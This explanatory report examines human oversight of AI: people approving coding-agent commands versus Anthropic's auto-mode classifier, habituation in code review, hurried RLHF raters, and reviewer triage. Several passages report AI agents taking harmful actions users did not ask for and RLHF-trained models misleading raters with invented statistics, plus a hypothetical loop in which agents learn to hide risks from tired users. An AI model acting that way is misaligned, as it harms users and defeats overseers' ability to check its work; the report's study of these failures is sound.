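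People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among decisions that weren't appealed is probably below 81%. That rate could still be well above zero, because many people don't appeal for reasons unrelated to the merits of their case, such as illness or the size of the bill. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake, since the patient's doctor may have sent new evidence.

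The figures for PxDx are even less informative. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, which would be 15,000 of the 300,000 refusals. According to ProPublica, a congressional committee chair noted that about 80% of appeals succeeded in another part of Cigna's business and suggested that PxDx might be wrongly refusing claims at a similar rate. But the 80% figure is for treatment that needs advance approval, while PxDx covers cheap, routine tests.

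A refusal can be wrong even when an appeal against it fails. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test Cigna refused through PxDx, lost his first appeal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, the condition the test was meant to detect. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

An insurer would get a better estimate of its error rate from a blind second review of a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed. If the review found 20 mistakes in 200 refusals, the true rate would probably lie between 6% and 14%. Across 300,000 refusals, that would mean 18,000 to 42,000 patients wrongly billed.

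## Approving the commands and code of AI agents

Programmers who use coding agents create their own review queue, unlike fraud analysts, whose queue comes from other people's transactions. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task by reading files, editing them and running commands on the programmer's computer. People can check its work before each action, when they can still prevent harm, and again after it finishes, when a reviewer decides whether to add the new code to the project.

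### How an agent asks for permission

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read and search files without asking permission. Until August 2026, it asked for the user's approval by default before changing a file or running a command. Users could tell it not to ask again about similar actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also left these decisions to the user by default.

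Approval requests add up because the agent takes many actions for each instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four user instructions, and each set off around ten actions on average, sometimes over 100. That comes to roughly 40 actions per session. If half of them need approval, a programmer who runs five sessions a day must answer 100 prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number at dozens or hundreds a day.

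Many approval prompts leave out what the user needs to know. Most show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so a user may not know what it would do even after studying the prompt. The same paper covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not explain the command's effect.

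### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command among these prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

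Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, a setting in which an AI classifier checks risky actions and blocks or allows them without asking the user. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
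|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. At their average rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught 6, perhaps because the features that led the classifier to miss these commands also made them look harmless to the testers.

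The testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did. If a company replaced reviewers like them with the classifier, it could run nearly eight times as many commands before the number of dangerous ones that got through exceeded the old number, as long as the share of dangerous commands stayed the same.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked about the same share throughout. This looks like habituation within a single session, whereas Vance and colleagues tracked the decline in attention to security warnings over three weeks.

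Even so, fading attention accounts for few of the misses. If the testers had kept up their early block rate of 17% for the whole session, they would have stopped about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did, and still missed 874.

Some of the decline may also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts. Anthropic does not say that it randomised the position of the dangerous command. If the command appeared after a set time, people who approved everything instantly would have answered more prompts by then than people who read each one. The group that reached 50 prompts would then contain a larger share of careless testers, even if nobody's attention had faded.

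### How far the result applies to real work

Anthropic published the test to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs and a destructive command in a test environment wouldn't have harmed them. Programmers whose own files are at risk have more reason to read the prompt, though they may also be in more of a hurry.

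Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers refused, so the test can't show how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If there were only ten, the classifier's 89% could largely come from missing one of them repeatedly.

People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

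The participants' task was easier than the one in Anthropic's test in several ways. More than a third of the actions were targets, so the prevalence effect was weaker. The prompts were in plain language, and participants had only 18 to answer. Even so, they blocked only 12% of the assistant's attempts to phone the airport, compared with 79% of its attempts to announce the user's trip publicly. If users caught 59.6% of the commands that Anthropic's classifier missed, they would add 6.6 percentage points to its catch rate instead of 0.6.

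Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts. In one group, an AI model approved 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the participant. Participants spent an average of 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds in the group that reviewed all 18 actions. But they blocked only 53.9% of the overreaching actions, which is not clearly different from the other group's 59.6%, given how small the groups were.

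Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among participants without rules. They may have felt protected by the rules they had just set, but the experiment does not establish the reason.

### How users respond to real prompts

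People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many click through without reading, but a careful user would also approve nearly all of them because most commands are safe.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work, so they evidently exercise judgement when they can understand a proposal and have an opinion about it. But rejections of plans are only loosely comparable to rejections of commands, since a user may reject a sound plan because they want something else.

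The 97% also leaves out actions that never produce a prompt. About 62% of users have turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. These users have dealt with the volume of decisions by letting Claude Code run commands without their approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off.

Programmers differ in how carefully they say they review agents' requests. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving each request defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

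Most respondents said they adjust their scrutiny to the risk. Over three-quarters said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 82% said they are more willing to approve an action in an isolated environment. This is sensible if people do it reliably, but Anthropic's testers missed most clearly dangerous commands. In another survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand.

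Experienced users may be shifting their scrutiny from approving actions to interrupting the agent, rather than giving it up. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, that figure passed 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their instructions.

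Checking the results works well for code, since a programmer can correct a bad edit. It helps much less with a command that deletes a database or sends a password to a stranger, because the harm is done before anyone sees the result.

Anthropic also looked for serious harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves, and an AI model graded the sessions. Anthropic doesn't say what share of each kind of session its systems flagged, so the figures don't give the risk in an average session.

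### What the classifier misses

The classifier did slightly worse on real mistakes in an earlier test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes 52 cases in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, someone whose agent takes 100 actions a day would get one false alarm every two or three days.

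The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so at least some employees caught a dangerous action while working. The collection can't include actions that nobody noticed, so the classifier's real miss rate could be higher.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a code change hasn't necessarily given it permission to overwrite the project's history. Users have an advantage over the classifier because they know what they meant. The testers in August had no plans of their own for the code, so an attentive owner could probably add more than the 0.6 points they added.

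Anthropic still advises users to check changes to high-stakes infrastructure themselves, and calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases. Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm. Fewer actions would also need approval there.

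### Growing approval of agents' code

Reviewers of finished code approve it much less often than users approve permission prompts. Yu and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews of agents' code that 400 people submitted on GitHub between January and July 2025. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews contained only comments.

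Changes also waited longer for a review, and reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The drop was concentrated among people whose approval rates rose, which could reflect either habituation or better code.

Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell while approval of agents' code rose. In January, reviewers approved agents' code less often than human-written code (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, approval of human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below the rate for agents' code.

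The two rates could have diverged because teams gave agents more of the easy work and left people the harder changes. The median size of agents' changes stayed about the same, which is slight evidence against this. But size is a crude measure of difficulty, since renaming a variable throughout a program can change more lines than fixing a subtle bug.

Approval rose with the number of agent-written changes a person had reviewed, not with the calendar date. If newer versions of the agents had written better code, the date should have mattered more. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval of each of three agents also rose by about nine percentage points, which suggests that the reviewers had changed. But date and experience increase together for any one reviewer, and all the agents received updates that year. Experienced users may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions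 or more suitable tasks, which would have improved the code they reviewed.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up study, weakens the case for habituation. The 10,104 comments it examined from the same data did not become shorter or less specific as reviewers gained experience, averaging 17.6 words at the start and 17.5 at the end. Reviewers who had stopped paying attention might have written more perfunctory comments, but they could also have kept writing good ones on the few changes they still read closely.

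Without an audit of the approved code, neither study can establish how much of the rise was justified.

### More code for each reviewer

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, where the number of code changes grew 3.1-fold and the load on each reviewer doubled, people reviewed 89% of changes before the rise and 68% after it. The share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 changes before the rise, that works out as follows:

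| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on two-thirds more changes than before, so the company's total review effort probably rose. But it did not keep up with the number of changes, and nine times as many had no human review. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the doubling in changes per reviewer probably understates the extra work.

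Reviewers at the company did not seem to scrutinize AI-written code less than other code. After controlling for author, month and size, changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval and merging. Much of that time may have been spent waiting, and AI-written changes may have been more complex than other changes of the same size.

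Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Those who had reviewed code before AI-written changes became common compared their experience then and now.

| | More than before | Less than before |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
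| Changes that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Authors who can't explain their changes | 49% | 26% |
| Subtly incorrect code | 40% | 26% |

Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those who were struggling may have been more eager to answer. Respondents were also comparing the present with their memory of the past. Still, the gap on several questions is too wide to be explained by small memory errors.

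Reviewers have also lost a way to decide which changes to focus on. They used to check code less closely when its author had a good record, but that record is a poor guide to code that an agent wrote and the author may not have read. One developer told Newman and colleagues that every change now needs the same scrutiny "as if an intern has written the code". AI review doesn't seem to solve the problem of volume. Most developers said it made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up.

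### Defects that reach users

None of these studies directly counts the defects that reviewers let through. At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, but the number of reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold because there were more changes. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all changes grew 1.8-fold. AI-written code could have contained more bugs, or developers could have had more time to fix old ones. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which somewhat supports the second explanation.

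The software analytics company Faros AI reports a similar contrast between each change and the total. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites its 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, the average change was 154% larger, and review took 91% longer. The total number of bugs rose by 9%, so if the figures for bugs and changes cover the same work, there were about 45% fewer bugs per change. The count includes only bugs already found. Teams may take longer to find the rest, because twice as many changes, each about two and a half times as large, would add up to about five times as much code.

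## Rating AI answers for training

Companies also pay people to judge AI answers so that a model can learn from their judgements. A rater who prefers the worse of two answers usually causes no immediate harm, because the answer may never reach a user. But the rating becomes part of the data that shape every answer the model gives later, whereas a radiologist who misses a tumour harms one patient.

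### How ratings become a reward model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A chatbot writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and fit a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score, $r$. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

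$$P(\text{A preferred})=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}$$

When two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of about 1.4 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 80%. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. People read few of these new answers.

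*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what developers want (such as a correct answer), what a rater with limited time approves, and what the reward model predicts. Developers use only the prediction to train the chatbot. If raters consistently overlook a kind of error, the reward model will probably overlook it too.

### Raters' working time

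Most public information about raters' time comes from the raters themselves. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey by the trade union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, covered 160 American data workers. Of the 69% who had target times for their tasks, more than half thought the targets were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on for that reason.

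One worker in the survey checks facts all day with five minutes per task. Another, who worked for the platform Outlier, sometimes had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. At 250 words a minute, reading 1,000 words takes four of those five minutes. Pay can add to the pressure. A third worker said that someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task is paid for only five.

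Some tasks allow much more time. In The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025), a former gig worker describes having up to three hours to find an image, write several questions about it and compose ideal answers. A manager told the worker that the quality of their work was high but their speed was counting against them. The company later reduced the time it paid for at the full rate.

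Google's raters have complained about deadlines for years. *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) cites documents that gave raters as little as three minutes to audit an answer. The guidelines told them to look for misleading content using what they knew or a quick web search, but did not require them to "perform a rigorous fact check." *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army* (Tangermann) summarises a 2025 Guardian investigation in which one rater described pressure to work faster on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

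Google told Bloomberg in 2023 that some of these workers may have been rating tone or presentation, and that it has many other ways to improve accuracy. It also disputed a claim that software flags raters who exceed their target times. In 2025 it told The Guardian that ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, hurried ratings would mainly distort Google's measurements of how good its models are. They could still affect the models indirectly if Google uses those measurements to decide what to change.

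Scrutiny can also fall even if the time limit isn't shortened. According to the union's report, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialist answers they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024 it began asking them to rate the parts they understood.

These are workers' accounts, and none measures how many ratings were wrong. The survey circulated on social media and through workers' networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to respond. Its respondents also include content moderators and people who rate search results.

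### If hurried mistakes are random

Suppose 80% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, and hurry flips a share $e$ of the labels at random. Answer A then wins a share of

$$0.8(1-e)+0.2e$$

which is 68% when $e$ is 0.2. Its lead over an even split shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18. In general, the lead shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$, and the number of labels needed to detect it grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$.

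| Labels flipped | Share preferring A | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 68% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 62% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 56% | 25 times |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

Suppose hurrying gives a company ten times as many labels but raises the share flipped from 10% to 30%. Each label then carries a quarter as much information, so the whole set carries 2.5 times as much as before. The faster raters would remain the better choice until they flipped about 37% of labels. The formula is most accurate for close calls, and for an 80% preference the gain is closer to twofold.

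The evidence-accumulation model psychologists use for hurried decisions gives a similar answer. It predicted that a reader who cut decision time to a tenth would make errors in 27% of cases instead of 1%. That error rate would be disastrous in a hospital, but for training a reward model, ten times as many labels of that quality would carry about 2.2 times the information of the slower set, because random errors cancel out over many labels. The errors narrow the gap between the scores of a better answer and a worse one, but the better answer still scores higher, so training still favours it.

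The company could also use the additional labels to have several raters judge each answer. If each rater is wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is right 84% of the time with five raters and 92% with eleven. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) used simulations based on real ratings, such as judgements of toxic comments, to study how many raters a test of a finished model needs. It found that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. But if only the majority verdict matters, rating more items helps more than adding raters to each one.

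### If hurried raters share a bias

Hurried raters' mistakes may systematically favor longer or more fluent answers, because raters can see length and fluency at a glance but have to check whether an answer is correct.

Suppose one answer in each pair is correct, and it is the longer one in 60% of pairs. A careful rater picks it 90% of the time. Hurried raters check only half of the pairs this carefully and choose the longer answer in the rest. Compare them with a group whose mistakes are random but equally common overall:

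| Share choosing the correct answer | When it is longer | When it is shorter | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half of pairs decided by length | 95% | 45% | 75% |

An audit that measured only overall accuracy would find no difference between the groups. But when the correct answer is shorter, most of the biased raters choose the wrong one, and collecting more labels makes that result look more certain. A majority of 101 such raters would be wrong about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always. The reward model would learn to score longer answers higher. A chatbot could easily exploit this because it can lengthen any answer, even when it can't find the correct one.

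*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters may prefer longer answers even when they are no better. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which training on votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange produced longer answers of lower quality. Hurry seems likely to strengthen the preference, because checking accuracy takes longer than judging length, but neither source establishes this.

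*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may make correlated errors, which reduces the number of labels that effectively count. The standard formula for $n$ labels whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ is

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.01 between labels, 1,000 labels carry as much information as 91 independent ones. Collecting ten times as many raises that to 99, an increase of about 9%. The paper presents this kind of bias as plausible and testable, but nobody knows the true correlation for timed raters.

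Some evidence suggests that errors in real rating data do not cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such problems mainly to people answering questions on which they have no settled opinion, which could happen without any time pressure. The remaining raters may differ from those removed in their values as well as their care, so the new verdicts aren't necessarily right.

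### Labelling with AI suggestions

AI can suggest a label for the rater to accept or change. In a small test reported in *AnnoABSA* (2026), eight people labelled the opinions in short texts. Suggestions cut the average time per example by 30%, from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. The paper cites larger reductions in other studies, including 73% for spotting propaganda in tweets.

A much larger experiment found no saving. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label excerpts from community conversations. In the main part, the excerpts came from discussions in New York about health and vaccines, and workers could choose from 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, either alone or with suggestions from GPT-4, now an old model.

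| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per excerpt | 54 | 66–79 |
| GPT-4 labels that at least three of five workers chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4 labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's apparent accuracy (F1 score, from 0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Workers with suggestions also had to rate how helpful these were, which may explain the extra time and could hide a small saving. They felt more confident and failed about as many basic comprehension checks as the others. Their labels had moved a long way towards the AI's, but a manager who looked only at viewing time, confidence and comprehension would have missed this. Unaided workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of 200 excerpts, while workers who saw the suggestions found it in 19.

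Some of the new labels may have been better, since the task is subjective and unaided workers often disagreed. But the rise in agreement among workers is not evidence of quality, because they had all seen the same suggestion. Testing GPT-4 against these labels partly compares it with itself, which is why its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 without any change to the model.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants checked AI readings of emissions tables. Those with a more favourable view of AI corrected fewer of its mistakes. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables did not affect how participants treated the next seven.

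The way an AI assistant presents its help also affects how well raters judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested raters who judged individual sentences with an AI assistant. When the assistant showed its verdict with its evidence and reasoning, or with its confidence, raters did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the assistant got wrong. Showing the reasoning with the verdict also made raters least likely to dismiss the assistant when it was right. The same explanation can thus reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other, as AI findings do for radiologists.

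### Judging answers that training has made persuasive

Wen and colleagues tested how well raters judge answers when a model has learned to win their approval. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading the model's argument for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

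The raters judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The study used two reward models for the reading task, one that imitated earlier judgements of the same kind of argument and one that imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. The catch rates below cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF | Errors in all judgements, before | Errors in all judgements, after |
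|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 59% | 35% | 43% | 59% |
| Reading, general reward model | 53% | 30% | 41% | 48% |
| Programming | 70% | 52% | 31% | 46% |

After training, raters approved the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though it was barely more correct. They caught a smaller share of the errors, and less effort doesn't explain this, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch because they supported false claims with invented statistics and more consistent arguments, and their faulty programs passed the simple tests that raters wrote.

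With the specific reward model, raters chose the wrong one of two answers 59% of the time. In the label arithmetic, adding more labels no longer helps at that error rate, because labels that are wrong more often than right train the reward model to prefer wrong answers.

But the training in this study had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward models were given none of the passage. The chatbot could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't have recognised it, so sounding convincing was almost the only way to score well. In the programming task, the training code also cut short about a third of the problems.

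Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading task with the general reward model, this time with full passages and a newer chatbot. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original study. When they kept the newer chatbot and cut the passages again, accuracy barely improved, but it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human ratings, the programming task or the training with the specific reward model.

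*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, was published with a reply from the original researchers. They say they left the passages out deliberately to imitate real supervision, since people with little time can't check long articles. They also note that cutting long inputs is common in such training. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned these choices and presented its setup as ordinary RLHF.

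As critics say, the study doesn't show what ordinary RLHF does. But a reward model that never sees the passage resembles a rater who never reads it, and the human results still show how well the resulting answers can fool people. The study also didn't test the effect of hurried training labels. Its time limits applied only to tests of the finished models, not to the people whose judgements trained the specific reward model. An experiment could test this by training one chatbot on three-minute ratings and another on careful ratings of the same answers, then comparing how often each is correct.

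### When approval becomes a training signal

Mitchell and colleagues propose that careless approval of AI agents could reinforce itself. A tired user approves plans that read smoothly. If developers count approvals as successes and train on them, the agent will produce more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim. Problems then become even harder to notice, so users approve more. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval is not a reliable sign that an action was correct and well checked.

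Suppose an agent can either disclose the risk in a plan or leave it out. In this invented example, attentive users approve 70% of plans that disclose the risk and 60% of plans that omit it, because they often spot the omission. Tired users approve 80% of plans that disclose the risk and 97% of plans that omit it. Training on approvals then favours disclosure as long as tired users make fewer than 37% of the decisions. Above that share, it favours omitting the risk, even though attentive users would still prefer to know about it.

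The evidence covers parts of this loop. Anthropic's testers blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session than early on, so approval can become less careful with repetition. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them. In the study by Wen and colleagues, raters caught a smaller share of errors in the trained answers, but the conditions were unrealistic.

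Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and report that this has happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users. They are less sure about feedback from paid raters. The loop is therefore more plausible for agents, because the person who approves an agent's plan is usually the agent's user. This does not show how far developers train on these approvals, and Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility without measuring it.

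They would use approval in training only if developers audit it against independent measures of how well people oversee the system. For example, a developer could have experts re-judge a random sample of approved plans and discount approvals from conditions in which users let many bad plans through. Without such a check, an approval is weak evidence that anyone examined the action, because users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts.

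### From human raters to AI raters

Developers increasingly replace human ratings with ratings from another AI model, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. An AI rater doesn't tire and can judge far more pairs of answers than people can. Mitchell and colleagues see this shift as another reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting these systems.

Using AI to rate answers removes the timer but may worsen shared errors. If one model rates every pair, its biases affect all of the labels. Adding a second model may not help much. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4's labels matched those of Llama, a model from another company, better than they matched unaided people's (an F1 score of 0.62 against 0.47). The two models may have been right where the people were wrong, but their labels were clearly not independent.

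The shift could also give people more time for each pair. If AI rates nine pairs in ten, the same paid hours allow ten times as long for each remaining pair. *Human-AI Complementarity* describes such an arrangement, in which people rate only the sentences where the AI's confidence is 0.62 or lower. People would then never see the AI's high-confidence mistakes, so a company would still need them to check some of the high-confidence ratings.

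## How many cases to send to a reviewer

Reviewers have limited attention, and both harmless and dangerous cases use it up. An organisation can therefore choose which cases get that attention. If it sends more cases for review, software decides fewer cases alone, but each reviewed case may get less scrutiny.

### Turan's model of reviewer capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this trade-off for people who approve the actions of coding agents. A program called a guard scores each action for risk, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, $r$, is the chance that they catch a dangerous action. It depends on the action's place in their queue, $\ell$, and on their capacity, $C$:

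$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\times\max(0,\ \ell-C)\bigr)$$

The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to case $C$, the reviewer's capacity. Each further case lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability falls to 50% at the 50th case and 20% at the 65th.

Turan applied this formula to 125 coding actions, many of them chosen to be hard to classify. Simple rules scored the clear ones and a language model scored the rest. The misses in the table include dangerous actions that the guard let run and those that the reviewer approved.

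| Reviewer capacity | Share of actions sent at the safest setting | Dangerous actions missed at that setting | Dangerous actions missed if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, which involved no human reviewers, sending every case to a reviewer was less safe than sending about two-thirds of them. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption, and suggests fitting the curve to real reviewers.

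The percentages also depend on an unusual set of actions, since Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous. The curve starts too high for at least some real reviewers. Turan's formula assumes that they initially block 100% of dangerous commands, but Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% even early in a session.

### An example with 100 cases

Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 receives 100 cases, with 10 dangerous ones spread evenly among them. Reliability averages 55.6%, so the reviewer catches about 5.6 of the 10. If a triage model instead sends only 40 cases, including 9 of the dangerous ones, reliability averages 94%, so the reviewer catches about 8.5.

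A poor triage model reverses the result. If it chooses cases no better than chance, the 40 cases contain only 4 dangerous ones and the reviewer catches 3.8.

| Cases sent | Dangerous cases among them | Dangerous cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 40, good triage | 9 | 8.5 |
| 40, mediocre triage | 6 | 5.6 |
| 40, triage no better than chance | 4 | 3.8 |

Triage therefore has to send the reviewer about six of the ten dangerous cases just to do as well as sending every case. An organisation can tell which row describes it only if someone also checks a sample of the cases it doesn't send, as U.S. Bank's investigators did with cases just below the alert thresholds.

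The harm from sending everything also depends on the order of the queue. If the reviewer worked through all 100 cases from most to least suspicious, they would catch the same 8.5 among the first 40 and have a 30% chance of catching the last dangerous case among the other 60. That makes about 8.8 in total, so by Turan's formula, sorting the queue catches more than withholding cases. A fraud team can sort a day's alerts this way, but a coding agent's guard has to handle each action as it arrives, because the agent can't wait until the end of the day for permission to run a command.

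Adding staff works too. Four reviewers who took 25 cases each would catch all ten dangerous ones.

### Learning to defer

Turan's guard chooses cases by their risk, without considering whether a person would judge them any better than the software. Learning to defer is a machine-learning method that compares the two. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe the standard version, which trains one part of a system to predict the right answer and another to decide when to hand the case over. The training data are past cases with the correct answer and a person's decision. Ideally, the system sends case $x$ to the person when

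$$P(\text{person is right}\mid x)\ \ge\ P(\text{AI is right}\mid x)$$

If the AI has a 70% chance of being right about a case and the person has an 80% chance, the case goes to the person. If the chances are 60% and 55%, the AI decides it. A simpler rule that sends people the cases the AI is least sure about might send them the second case too, lowering the chance of a correct decision from 60% to 55%.

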